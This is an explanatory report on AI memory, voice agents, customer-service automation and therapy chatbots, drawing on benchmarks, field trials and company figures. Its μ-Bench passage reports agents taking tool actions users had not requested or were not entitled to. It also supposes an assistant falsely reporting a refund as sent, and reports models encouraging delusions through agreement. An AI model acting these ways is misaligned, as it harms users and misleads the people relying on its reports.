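People who return to an assistant after a week expect it to remember them. A language model keeps nothing between conversations by itself, so other software has to save notes and give it the relevant ones. Similarly, in a very long conversation, the software replaces the older part with a summary to save space. *MIRAGE* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on charts and screenshots shown earlier in the same session, both before and after such a summary. A model could answer correctly without finding the right source, so a correct answer did not prove that it had remembered anything. Pushing models to look up the source helped some of them late in the conversation, but made results worse after the summary, because the stored evidence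 had deteriorated and searching could not recover the missing details.

### Speaking in real time

The simplest way to give a language model a voice is to connect it to two other programs, one that turns the caller's speech into text and one that reads the model's reply aloud. A company can use any text model this way and keep a record of exactly what the model received. But each step takes time, and a transcript loses most of the caller's tone of voice. The software must also estimate when the caller has finished speaking, and mistakes cause interruptions or awkward silences.

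A full-duplex system listens and speaks at the same time. It can stop when the user interrupts and keep talking when the user only murmurs "mm-hmm", if it can tell the two apart. Many newer full-duplex systems use models that take in and produce sound without a transcript in between.

A chain can be good enough for a long structured conversation. Leybzon, Gillen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Telephone Surveying*, used one to conduct a real opinion survey of up to 123 questions, which takes about half an hour. They called 104 members of an American survey panel, and 70 picked up. The interviewer said at the start that it was an AI, and 29 people hung up during the introduction. Of the 41 who answered at least one question, 30 finished, though some of them took a shorter version with 46 questions. Among those who started the full version, 57% finished. The study had no human interviewer for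 comparison, so we can't tell how many of the 29 objected to the AI and how many just didn't want to take a survey.

In the first trial, six weeks before the second, only 32% of those who got past the introduction finished the interview. The system stuttered, misheard uncommon words and sometimes fell silent because it and the respondent were each waiting for the other to speak. It also recorded people who said "liberal" as "somewhat liberal" without asking whether they meant "very liberal", an error that would go undetected during the interview. The developers fixed these faults before the second trial, but the questions and the days of the week also changed. VKL Research, the company that built the interviewer, co-wrote the study.

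*Voice AI in Firms* (Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel, 2025) was a far larger study with a proper comparison group. Jabarian and Henkel worked with a recruitment firm hiring customer service staff in the Philippines. They randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. The AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, 18% more people starting work and 17% more still in the job after 30 days. Professional recruiters had expected the AI to do worse. Of the applicants who could choose, 78% chose the AI.

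This is strong evidence that a machine can conduct a useful spoken conversation, and the result is much better than tests of voice systems on customer service would suggest. In *τ-Voice*, Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) ran such tests at Sierra, a company that sells AI customer service agents. They tested voice systems from Google, OpenAI and xAI on 278 tasks in shopping, air travel and telecoms, with another model playing the customer. GPT-5, working in text with time to reason, completed 85% of the tasks. The voice systems completed between 31% and 51% when the customer spoke clearly with an American accent and did not interrupt. With background noise, a poor line, various accents and interruptions, they completed between 26% and 38%.

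In one simulated call, a customer wants to exchange a jigsaw puzzle and correct an address. The agent starts talking before the customer has finished the first sentence. A minute later the customer cuts in to say "Jigsaw first", and the agent stops, then stays silent for five seconds. When the customer asks someone else to wait a moment, the agent replies, telling the customer to take their time. None of these errors would necessarily ruin the call, but all three happen within a minute and a half.

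OpenAI's voice system replied fastest, in 0.9 seconds, but almost always reacted to sounds and remarks that it should have ignored. xAI's completed the most tasks but also interrupted customers the most. With clear sound, accents lowered xAI's score by 38% and barely changed Google's, so a company that tested xAI's system only on American speakers would greatly overestimate its performance. The gap between voice and text was already large when the sound was clear, so mishearing doesn't explain most of it. In those conditions, the voice systems scored close to text models that answer without reasoning first. A text model can reason for as long as it needs, but a voice system can't, because a long silence makes callers wonder whether the line has gone dead.

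Job interviews and opinion surveys avoid many of these difficulties. An AI interviewer knows the questions in advance, leads the conversation and doesn't need to change anything in a database. If it mishears one word in a long answer about someone's last job, the recruiter can probably still judge the answer. In a customer service call, the customer leads, and one wrong letter in an email address can stop the agent from finding the account.

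A voice agent in a car, a home or a meeting must also deal with several people at once. *μ-Bench* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 systems in late November 2026 on situations such as a drive to the airport, where a parent has to arrive by ten and a child wants to stop at a park. A session counted as a success only if the agent handled everyone's requests properly and kept private information private. The highest success rate was 62% in sessions that involved only talking and 65% in those that involved tools. Success rates were lower in groups of four to seven people than in groups of two or three, by 20% to 29% for the four systems that could use tools.

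Some of the sessions scored as successes also included unauthorized actions. The agent had to say on whose behalf it was using a tool, and the software accepted its answer without checking the voice. Software that checks a bank assistant's requests would be of little use if it worked this way. Depending on the system, between 22% and 72% of the sessions with tools included at least one action that the person speaking had not requested or had no right to request. Counting those sessions as failures lowers the best score from 65% to 52.5%.

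### Getting the task done every time

τ-Voice took its tasks and its marking from a series of tests that began in 2024 with τ-bench, which covers customer service by text for a shop and an airline. One language model plays the customer and follows private instructions about what the customer wants. The assistant under test has the company's rules and a set of tools for reading and changing its records. At the end, a program compares the records with what they should be. An assistant that is charming throughout but cancels the wrong order fails. A later version, τ²-bench, added telecoms problems in which the customer has to do part of the work, such as changing a setting on a phone. Bhosale and colleagues report that success fell by 18 to 25 points when assistants had to guide a customer instead of acting alone.

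τ-bench also introduced a measure of reliability called pass^k, the chance that an assistant succeeds in all of k separate runs of the same task. If p is the chance of success in one run of a task, and the runs are independent, the chance of k successes in a row is p^k, and

pass^k = the average of p^k over all tasks.

Suppose an assistant succeeds in 80% of runs overall. If it has an 80% chance on every task, pass^8 is 0.8^8, or about 17%. If it always succeeds at 80% of the tasks and always fails at the rest, pass^8 is still 80%. Narayanan wanted to tell these two kinds of assistant apart, but the usual score, pass^1, is 80% for both.

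Researchers don't know p exactly, so they estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs. If c of a task's n runs succeed, the estimate is the number of ways to pick k runs from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to pick k runs from all n. Bhosale and colleagues ran each task five times and reported pass^3. If four of the five runs succeed, four of the ten possible sets of three runs contain only successes, so the task contributes a score of 40%.

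The simulated callers called about banking, insurance, travel, healthcare and deliveries, and in a sixth group of tasks the agent guided someone on foot through a city. xAI's Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 did best, completing 49% of its runs, but its pass^3 was roughly half that. The table gives the figures for three of the other systems, along with what pass^3 would be if every task were equally hard.

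| System | One run | All three runs | All three, if tasks were equally hard | At least one of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 | 43% | 21% | 8% | 66% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live | 40% | 17% | 6% | 64% |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1-mini | 19% | 6% | 1% | 36% |

The systems' results were more consistent across repeated runs than chance alone would produce, so some tasks must be easier for them than others. A company could in principle find the easy tasks and automate only those, but subject alone is a poor guide to which tasks are easy. GPT-Realtime-2.1 did best on travel, where it completed 67% of runs but succeeded in all three runs on only 37% of tasks. In banking, it completed 20% of runs and succeeded in all three on 6% of tasks.

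The first column matters to a customer who calls once, while the second matters to the company, which will get the same request thousands of times and wants to know whether it can let the agent work unsupervised. The last column matters where someone can check several attempts and keep the best, as a programmer can with code. An agent on the telephone usually gets only one attempt, and if it blocks the wrong card, the customer loses the use of that card before anyone can catch the mistake.

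People who call a bank have to prove who they are, and the systems misheard about one in six of the names, numbers and other credentials spoken over a simulated telephone line. GPT-Realtime-2.1 had the lowest error rate, at about 10%, and its smaller version had twice that. Better reasoning won't help an agent that mishears an account number, although the agent could ask the caller to repeat it or send a code by text message.

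These tests were harder than many real calls, because the simulated callers had already failed to solve their problem by self-service and the agent was not allowed to hand them over to a person. A bank could allow handover, as SEB does. But it can't work out from a low score alone how much handover would help, because an agent that gives up scores the same as one that changes the wrong record. These failures are very different in the cost formula, since giving up leads to a handover, while a wrong change may go unnoticed. The other measurements give a hint about which kind of failure occurred. Every system except Nova 2 Sonic made more tool calls than the task needed in at least half of the simulated calls to companies. Many of the extra tool calls may have been harmless look-ups, but the excess was greatest in travel, where doing nothing was most often the right response.

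## What has AI done to customer service?

Tests with simulated callers can reveal an assistant's faults, but they can't show how it affects a company's customers and staff once it is in use. Field experiments, company accounts and employment figures are better evidence of those effects.

### How a service agent works

Suppose a customer opens a shop's app and types that her new kettle has arrived without a lid and she wants her money back. She is logged in, so the app gives the assistant her customer number along with the message, whereas on the telephone the assistant would first have to ask who she was and check the answer. The assistant then uses a tool to look up her recent orders and finds a $32 kettle delivered nine days ago.

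Next the assistant retrieves the shop's policy on faulty goods, which allows a refund or a replacement part within 30 days but requires an employee's approval for refunds over $50. The kettle qualifies for either. Since a refund is awkward to undo, a well-designed assistant tells the customer it will return $32 to her card and waits for her to agree before it calls the refund tool. If the payment then fails and the assistant still tells her the money is on its way, nobody may notice the mistake until the refund fails to arrive.

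If the kettle had cost $80, or the customer had mentioned scalding herself, the assistant should have handed her over to an employee, preferably with a summary so she didn't have to start again.

In early 2024, Taobao, Alibaba's main shopping site, received about 400,000 requests a day for chats about problems with orders. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot that looked up the customer's orders and suggested solutions from a fixed list. If that didn't help, the customer could chat with an employee in the same window.

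### When is a problem solved?

Companies often judge an assistant by its resolution rate, the share of contacts it settles without an employee. Software can easily record whether an employee joined a conversation, but recording whether the customer's problem was solved is much harder. Suppose the customer with the kettle gets useless replies from the assistant on three days and asks for an employee on the fourth. If the company counts every chat without a handover as resolved, her one problem produces three successes and one failure, a resolution rate of 75%. If she gives up after the third day, the rate is 100%. A company can also raise its rate by making the button for reaching a person harder to find.

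Checking whether customers come back is more informative. Alibaba tracks whether a customer returns with the same issue within three days. By this standard its human agents often failed too, since 38% of their chats led to another contact. Some of those customers may only have wanted an update on a refund already on its way.

Counting repeat contacts also misses the customers who give up. To find them, the company would have to check whether refunds were actually sent, or question a random sample of people whose chats never involved an employee. Ratings are a poor substitute, because customers rated only about 15% of the Taobao chats. Polls about how much people dislike chatbots deserve even more caution when they are paid for by a company that sells service software or staff, because it can choose questions that favour its product.

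### Helping human agents

The best evidence on AI in service work comes from studies of tools that advise employees during a conversation. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed about 5,000 agents who provided technical support to businesses. It found that an AI assistant raised the number of issues they resolved per hour by about 15%, which means the same number of issues takes about 13% fewer hours of work. Less experienced and less skilled agents gained the most. According to Ni and colleagues, the assistant made little difference on average to customer satisfaction or to the share of problems resolved, and the results suggest that it passed on the better agents' methods to the others.

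Alibaba tested a similar tool on Taobao in a four-week randomised trial in January and February 2024. It gave the tool to 2,895 of the 5,940 agents in the trial, all of whom had less than a year in the job. The tool suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it, for example that the customer was asking about an exchange and the agent could offer to speed it up. Agents could send a suggestion with one click, edit it or ignore it. Those with the tool used suggestions in just over a fifth of their chats, and 18% of these agents never used any.

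The average effects were small. Agents with access to the assistant took 7.9% less time to identify the problem, but their chats were only 1.1% shorter, about five seconds in a chat of nearly eight minutes. Their ratings rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale, and customers came back with the same problem about as often as before. Ni and colleagues point out that Alibaba's rules about what agents could offer had not changed. The assistant could help agents understand a problem sooner and explain things better, but it didn't give them new ways to solve it.

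The estimated effects of using the suggestions in every chat are about four times as large. These estimates come from agents who started using the tool when they got access, so they may not hold for agents who ignored it.

Ni and colleagues also divided the agents into five groups by their customer ratings in the four weeks before the trial. The table shows how access to the assistant affected each group.

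| Agents by earlier rating | Time to identify the problem | Length of chat | Customer rating, out of 5 | Repeat contacts within three days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | −6.4% | −5.7% | +0.81 | no clear change |
| Second fifth | −10.4% | no clear change | +0.19 | no clear change |
| Middle fifth | −10.9% | −2.3% | +0.08 | no clear change |
| Fourth fifth | −7.1% | no clear change | no clear change | no clear change |
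| Top fifth | −3.9% | no clear change | −0.28 | +0.9 points |

The top agents identified problems a little faster, but their customers liked the service less and contacted it again more often. Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted these agents' work. Taobao agents usually have two or three chats open at once. When the top agents used the assistant, they spent more time in their other chats and took longer to reply in the current one, especially in the later stages, after the assistant had made its suggestions. Most of the extra repeat contacts came within ten minutes, which suggests that some chats ended before the customer's problem was resolved. The disruption explanation is reasonable, though the increase in time spent on other chats is barely statistically significant.

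The changes in ratings also need some caution. An agent with very low ratings one month has probably had some bad luck and will tend to do better the next month anyway, while an agent with very high ratings will tend to slip. Comparing agents who have the assistant with equally rated agents who don't should cancel this out. But ratings in the lowest group rose by 0.80 points, and the estimated effect of the assistant is 0.81. If both figures are right, the lowest-rated agents without the assistant did not improve at all, which is hard to believe. In the top group, ratings fell by 0.16 while the estimated effect is a fall of 0.28, so the top agents without the assistant would have had to get even better. Some of the apparent levelling is probably luck evening out. This doubt applies less to the rise in repeat contacts, because Ni and colleagues didn't sort the agents by repeat contacts.

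Agents still differed in performance when they used the assistant, with an average rating of 2.98 in the lowest group and 3.85 in the top group. The top group was the best of a fairly new workforce, most of whom had started four or five months earlier. The trial doesn't show how an agent with ten years' experience would have fared, or what a more capable model would do now.

### Answering questions before a sale

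An assistant can also do work that a company never paid anyone to do. In *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) report seven randomised experiments conducted between September 2023 and June 2024 at a large online retailer that sells in more than 100 countries and supports about 20 languages. A chatbot that answered shoppers' questions before they bought had the largest effect on sales, raising them by up to 16.3%.

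The gain came from more people buying, and the amount each buyer spent hardly changed. Fang and colleagues found no rise in returns and no fall in customer ratings in the experiments where they had such data. This is some evidence that the retailer was not just talking people into buying things they didn't want, although some shoppers neither return a disappointing purchase nor rate it badly. Newer and less active shoppers responded most to the retailer's AI tools, perhaps because they had more to ask.

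Shoppers in the comparison group had no live help before buying, so the experiment showed only that the chatbot did better than no answer. A person might have sold even more. But the retailer had evidently not thought it worth employing people for this, so the chatbot probably replaced nobody. In other experiments, AI helped existing staff and sellers. Translating live chats raised customers' reported satisfaction by 5.2%, and a tool that helped sellers dispute chargebacks, in which a customer's bank takes back a payment, raised their success rate by 15%.

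These experiments measured the short-term effect on one retailer. Some of the extra sales may have come from customers who would otherwise have bought elsewhere, so the gain could shrink if every shop adds a similar chatbot. One of the researchers worked for the retailer, and two others had been its consultants.

### Klarna and Salesforce

The best-known attempt to replace service staff is at Klarna, a company that lets shoppers pay for purchases later. In 2024, OpenAI, whose technology Klarna uses, published results from the first month of Klarna's AI assistant. The assistant had 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats, and did as much work as 700 full-time agents. Customers finished in under two minutes instead of 11, and repeat inquiries fell by 25%.

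The figure of 700 agents is plausible. It implies about 3,300 conversations per agent per month. If each conversation took a person 11 minutes, an agent working 160 hours a month would need to handle nearly four at once, somewhat more than Taobao's agents do. But the figure measures how much work the assistant did, and some customers may have asked it things they would never have queued to ask a person. The fall from 11 minutes to two is also hard to interpret, because an assistant mainly answers simple questions and the 11 minutes may include harder ones.

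According to Customer Experience Dive, a trade publication, Klarna laid off workers and paused hiring in 2024 while preparing to sell shares to the public. In May 2025 it turned back to human agents and began hiring for what its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, called an "Uber type" workforce. He said customers should always have the option of speaking to a person. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, said customers had complained about generic answers and that Klarna's AI assistant couldn't handle more complicated questions. Klarna had also lost employees who knew the company well. Klarna reported no drop in customer satisfaction. Both accounts could be true if the assistant did well on simple questions, which make up most of what customers ask.

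Klarna kept the assistant after it started hiring people again. In November 2025, Siemiatkowski said that the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million. Klarna's customer service and operations cost $50 million in the third quarter, up from $42 million a year earlier, but the number of active users had grown by 32%, so the cost per user fell by about 10%. We can't tell from these figures whether it would have fallen less, or risen, without AI.

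There is also little sign that the assistant was taking over a growing share of the work. Its workload rose from the equivalent of 700 agents to 853, an increase of 22%, which is less than the growth in users over the year to that autumn. In May 2025 a Klarna spokesperson was still saying that the assistant handled two-thirds of inquiries and that repeat issues had fallen 25%, the same figures as after the first month.

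Computer Weekly reports that Klarna's workforce fell from about 5,500 in 2022 to below 3,000 in 2025 because Klarna didn't replace staff who left. These figures cover all staff, including engineers and marketers, so they don't measure how many customer service jobs disappeared.

Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in August 2025 that the company had cut its support staff from about 9,000 to about 5,000, Customer Experience Dive reported. He credited AI agents with handling millions of conversations. Salesforce sells AI agents to other companies, so it had a commercial reason to advertise the cut. The figures also don't show how many of the roughly 4,000 people lost their jobs and how many moved to other work in the company.

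### How many companies have cut staff?

Unlike Klarna and Salesforce, most companies have not cut customer service jobs because of AI. The research and advisory company Gartner surveyed 321 customer service leaders in October 2025, and 20% said they had reduced staff because of AI (Gartner, 2025). Another 55% said their staffing was stable while they handled more customers.

Gibson (2026), in *AI's effect on customer service headcount*, reports that 21% of the 275 leaders in a later Gartner survey had cut staff because of AI. The share of companies making cuts had barely changed since the earlier survey, although models had improved a great deal. A survey of this size can easily miss a change of a few percentage points, but it would probably have detected widespread replacement of staff.

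The companies that made cuts had reduced their number of human agents by an average of 16.7% over 18 months. If these companies were the same average size as the others, they cut about 3.5% of all the agents in the companies surveyed. The true figure could be quite different if large call centres cut more or less than small ones.

Companies can also shrink a workforce without laying anyone off. In the same survey, 45% of leaders reported a hiring freeze and 39% were moving agents to other parts of the business, while only 20% were using forced reductions. If a quarter of a call centre's staff leave every year, a one-year freeze cuts headcount by a quarter, and people who would have applied for the vacant jobs have to look elsewhere. Some companies would have frozen hiring even without AI. More layoffs may be coming, since Gartner (2026) reported in April that 31% of leaders had made or planned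 AI-driven layoffs by the end of March 2027.

Some of the cuts have not lasted. In the survey of 275 leaders, 7% had rehired people after earlier reductions, and 11% planned to do so within 18 months. Gartner (2026) had predicted in February that half of the companies that cut service staff because of AI would rehire by 2027. If the companies that rehired are among the 21% that reported cuts, about a third of those that cut have already rehired. Kathy Ross, a Gartner analyst, thinks these companies cut staff because of what they expected AI to do, before it had shown that it could handle the work. Only 4% of service organisations got the return they had expected from AI, according to *AI ROI falls short for customer service* (Gibson, 2026). This doesn't mean that the other 96% lost money, since a project can fall short of an optimistic forecast and still save some.

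### Call centre jobs around the world

Employment figures also reflect the hiring freezes and the jobs that companies moved abroad. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, from October 2026, reports that the number of call centre workers worldwide is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Of 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the last eight were lower than a year earlier, and the latest fall was the steepest. The decline began in high-income countries.

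It is hard to say how much of this is due to AI. The decline coincided with the spread of chatbots, but companies could also have been moving customers to apps and websites. Revelio Labs compared call centres with other office work in middle-income countries, where the two had grown together before ChatGPT. Since then, other office work has kept growing while call centre employment has stalled or fallen. A general slump in office work therefore can't explain the difference, but something other than AI that affected only call centres still could.

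By contrast, employment in the sector has grown in the Philippines, one of the main countries to which foreign companies outsource calls. Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them* puts it at 2 million in 2025, nearly twice as many as in 2016. Most of that period came before ChatGPT, so this growth is weak evidence of AI's effect. But the industry was still growing in August 2026, according to *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't* (Sellers, 2026), even though OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that customer support would be "totally gone".

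Philippine growth and a global decline are compatible if work is moving out of richer countries. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that AI may be making it easier to trade labour between countries by reducing language barriers. An American company might close a call centre at home and hire in Manila, with AI helping the new agents communicate. In the American figures, this could look like AI replacing workers, even though workers in Manila would be doing much of the work.

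Some economists also think that cheaper service will create more demand for it, much as more efficient steam engines led people to burn more coal in the 19th century. Demand would have to grow enough to protect jobs. If agents resolve 15% more issues per hour, customers must bring 15% more issues to keep total working hours the same. The forum post *Where will call center workers go* argues that they probably won't, because the number of calls to answer is more or less fixed. Few people would report more lost bank cards because the calls had become cheaper to answer. Companies can find new questions to answer, as the online retailer did, but its chatbot answered them. The post puts the cost of a call at $2 to $10 when a person answers and pennies when an AI does, and argues that automation has been slow mainly because the technology isn't good enough yet.

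Growth in other office work has been of limited help to people who leave call centres in the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied. Only 10.8% of those who change occupation go into technical support, customer success (helping clients make good use of a product), or software and data, where median pay is 7% to 13% higher. Half move to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

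## Can AI give therapy-like support?

To test whether a program helps people with depression, researchers ask its users how they feel before and after using it, then compare their answers with those of similar people who got something else. They rely on these answers because they have no record of success to look up, as a shop does when it checks whether a customer's refund arrived. Much of the disagreement about AI therapy is about what the comparison group should get.

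### How the programs work

Some programs follow a script. The best known was Woebot, which launched on Facebook Messenger in 2017, according to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025). It taught exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which helps people notice and change the thoughts and habits that keep them anxious or depressed. If a student types that she is going to fail her exam and everyone will despise her, the software sorts her message into one of its preset categories and follows the matching branch, which might lead to a short lesson on expecting the worst. It may choose the wrong branch or miss a plea for help that its designers didn't foresee. But it can only send sentences that someone at the company wrote, which is a safeguard when the user is ill.

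Generative programs built for mental health compose each reply with a language model. A team at Dartmouth College has been developing one called Therabot since 2019 and trained it on material from established psychotherapy practice. Therabot can respond to what a user wrote, but it can also give wrong replies that nobody wrote or checked beforehand. Michael Heinz, the psychiatrist who led its trial, says in Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) that "patients can say anything to it, and it can say anything back." If Therabot detects suicidal thoughts, it shows a button for calling emergency services or a crisis line. A company can also combine scripted and generative replies. *Safety and User Experience* describes a two-week trial in 2023 in which 160 people used either the scripted Woebot or a version with generative elements.

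Many people use a general assistant such as ChatGPT, which follows no course of treatment. Its developer trains it to respond safely to distress and adds software that checks for signs of danger. In September 2025 OpenAI began sending some conversations that showed acute distress to its reasoning models, which it said apply safety guidelines more consistently (Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025)). The assistant can also suggest a crisis line, but normally no clinician has assessed the user or monitors the conversation.

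### Woebot and Therabot

The first trial of Woebot, in 2017, involved 70 people aged 18 to 28 from a university community. For two weeks, 34 of them used Woebot, and the other 36 got a link to an e-book about depression in students. The review *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* reports that depression fell more in the Woebot group, with an effect size of about 0.44, but that anxiety did not differ clearly between the groups.

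An effect size, usually written d, is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread:

d = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation.

If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.44 means that a randomly chosen Woebot user would be doing better than a randomly chosen reader of the e-book about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. This is a respectable result for two weeks with a free program, but the participants knew which group they were in, and a link to an e-book is easy to ignore.

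Woebot Health later ran a harder test, comparing a version of Woebot for teenagers with a CBT skills group led by people. Its conference poster, *Non-inferiority of a Relational Agent*, reports that Woebot was no worse than the group at reducing depression after four weeks, by the company's chosen standard. Even so, the company closed the app on 30 June 2025. New Atlas' *Therapy shock* reports that industry experts mostly blamed the difficulty of providing safe, effective mental health care online.

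Three months before that, the Dartmouth team had published the first clinical trial of a generative therapy chatbot, *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau et al., 2025). The researchers used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 American adults who had major depression, generalised anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder. They gave the chatbot, Therabot, to 106 participants and put the other 104 on a waiting list. The app prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four.

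After eight weeks, symptoms had fallen by an average of 51% among Therabot users with depression and 31% among those with anxiety. In the group at risk of eating disorders, worries about weight and body image fell by 19%. All three groups improved significantly more than people on the waiting list at both four and eight weeks. On average, users spent about six hours with the program and sent it 260 messages. They rated their bond with it, meaning their trust in it and sense of shared goals, about as highly as patients typically rate theirs with a human therapist.

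Staff reviewed Therabot's conversations and stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts. They also corrected 13 inappropriate replies, such as medical advice, which is only about one correction for every 2,000 messages users sent. But at the same rate per user, a service with a million similar users would need staff to step in over safety concerns about 140,000 times in the same period. Heinz said that no generative program was ready to work in mental health without supervision.

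Psychologist Nicholas Jacobson, the study's senior author, called the results comparable to those of the best outpatient therapy. The trial can't establish this because it didn't assign anyone to see a therapist. The comparison is with patients in other studies, who may have been more or less ill and may have answered different questionnaires. The trial compared Therabot's users with people on a waiting list, so the program's advice could account for all or only some of the difference between the groups. Therabot's users got daily attention and had reason to expect improvement, while the others knew they were getting nothing yet and may have put off looking for help elsewhere. Heinz and colleagues call for trials comparing Therabot with an active alternative and with the same amount of in-person therapy.

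### Comparisons with people, ChatGPT and self-help

Several trials published in 2026 used a tougher comparison. The most informative was a Swedish trial, *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring, 2026). It tested a nine-week online course with exercises such as facing a social situation that participants feared. Some participants got weekly written feedback from a therapist. Others got feedback that an OpenAI model had drafted and a psychologist had checked. The researchers told half of each group the truth about the feedback's source and misled the other half, to separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of people's beliefs about its source. A fifth group took the course with no feedback, and a sixth was put on a waiting list.

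Participants answered a social anxiety questionnaire scored from 0 to 68, and their average score at the start was about 40. After allowing for missing answers, people with AI feedback ended 1.15 points worse than people with human feedback. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 3.6 points better to 5.9 points worse. To call AI feedback no worse than a therapist's, Hlynsson and colleagues needed to rule out a disadvantage of more than 3.3 points, and they couldn't. They planned for 480 participants but stopped at 263, and only 96 of the 176 people who were supposed to get feedback answered the final questionnaire.

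The other groups make the result harder to interpret. People who took the course ended almost 14 points better than those on the waiting list, who hardly changed. Yet people who took it without feedback averaged 24.4 at the end, against 26.2 for people with feedback. If a therapist's feedback added nothing, AI feedback could match it without helping either. We can't be sure it added nothing, because only 20 of the 44 people in the group without feedback answered at the end. But the large improvement over the waiting list evidently came mostly from the course, which the AI did not write. If the trial had included only an AI group and a waiting list, the AI would have appeared responsible for all of the improvement.

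The psychologist approved every AI draft without changing a word, but there were too few drafts to show that checking is unnecessary. Even if all 88 people in the AI groups had received nine messages each, that would be fewer than 800 messages, and 800 messages without a fault are compatible with a fault rate of about one in 270. That rate might be acceptable in a course on shyness but not in a service for people who are suicidal.

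Huang, Wu and colleagues got a less encouraging result with an older model in *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms* (2026). They randomly assigned 90 anxious young adults in China to a chatbot using GPT-3.5, to trained psychology and psychiatry students, or to no treatment. Anxiety fell significantly in both treatment groups, but at the end neither was significantly better off than the untreated group. Although the researchers had told both treatment groups that they were talking to an AI, those who talked to the students rated the treatment as much more helpful than those who talked to the chatbot did. GPT-3.5 was already dated when the trial took place in 2024, and a current model might do better.

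A chatbot built for therapy may help little more than a good general one. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak et al., 2026) compared ChatMind, an app that leads users through structured sessions, with ChatGPT and with no support. After three weeks, one measure of depression had improved in both chatbot groups relative to the group without support, by 0.47 standard deviations with ChatMind and 0.44 with ChatGPT. There was no significant effect on a second measure of depression, or on anxiety or well-being. Only 39% of the ChatMind group completed all nine sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group. The 147 participants were volunteers, some of whom came from another app by ChatMind's parent company, and they did not need a diagnosis to take part.

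*GenAI-DBT* (2026) suggests the same, though with only 45 people. For 30 days they learned mindfulness skills from a web page, a general chatbot or a chatbot with guidance from dialectical behaviour therapy, which teaches people to manage strong emotions. People who used the specialised chatbot practised more regularly and had longer conversations. But their ratings of their own mindfulness, mood and control over their emotions did not improve significantly more than those of people who only read the web page.

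Reviews that pool many trials find some benefit for depression, but they differ in how certain that benefit is. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* found that depression was 0.40 standard deviations lower with a chatbot across ten studies, while anxiety was practically the same across eight. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* found an average benefit for depression of 0.46 standard deviations, but the confidence interval includes zero. Results also varied so much between trials that a new one could find anything from a very large benefit to a moderate harm. The results were much more consistent when the 2017 Woebot trial was left out.

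The benefit tends to disappear when the comparison group also has a program to talk to. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, a review of trials with students, found that chatbots reduced depression and anxiety by a little over 0.4 standard deviations compared with little or no support. But in the two trials that compared a chatbot called MYLO with ELIZA, a keyword program from 1966, the review found no reliable advantage for depression. These trials suggest that some of the benefit comes from putting a problem into words, regardless of which program reads them. However, both trials predate current language models and the estimate is very imprecise, so they don't show that ELIZA is as good as Therabot.

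Offering people a chatbot may also achieve nothing. About one woman in eight has depressive symptoms around the time of a birth (Shroff, 2026, *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression*). *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) reports that giving new and expectant mothers access to a generative chatbot did not reduce anxiety or depression over a year. Access alone is a weaker treatment than Therabot's daily prompts, but it is closer to what most people with a chatbot on their phone have.

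### When a user is in danger

An average improvement can hide serious harm to a few people. In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses*, Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models followed basic standards of good therapy. The models expressed stigma towards people with mental illnesses and responded badly to some common and critical conditions. For example, they encouraged delusions, probably because they tend to agree with the user. Larger and newer models had the same faults. Moore and colleagues concluded that language models should not replace therapists. They tested models such as GPT-4o, which have since been replaced.

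OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) reports that an updated GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted in 91% of difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77% for the previous version. Clinicians found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the updated model than from GPT-4o. OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to go wrong, so the 9% failure rate doesn't mean that 9% of real users in danger get a bad reply. The company also wrote the standard for the test, and clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was acceptable.

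The same report estimates that 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT then had 800 million weekly users, so that was about 1.2 million people. Another 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With so many users, some will be suicidal whatever the assistant does, so these figures don't show how many people ChatGPT harmed or helped.

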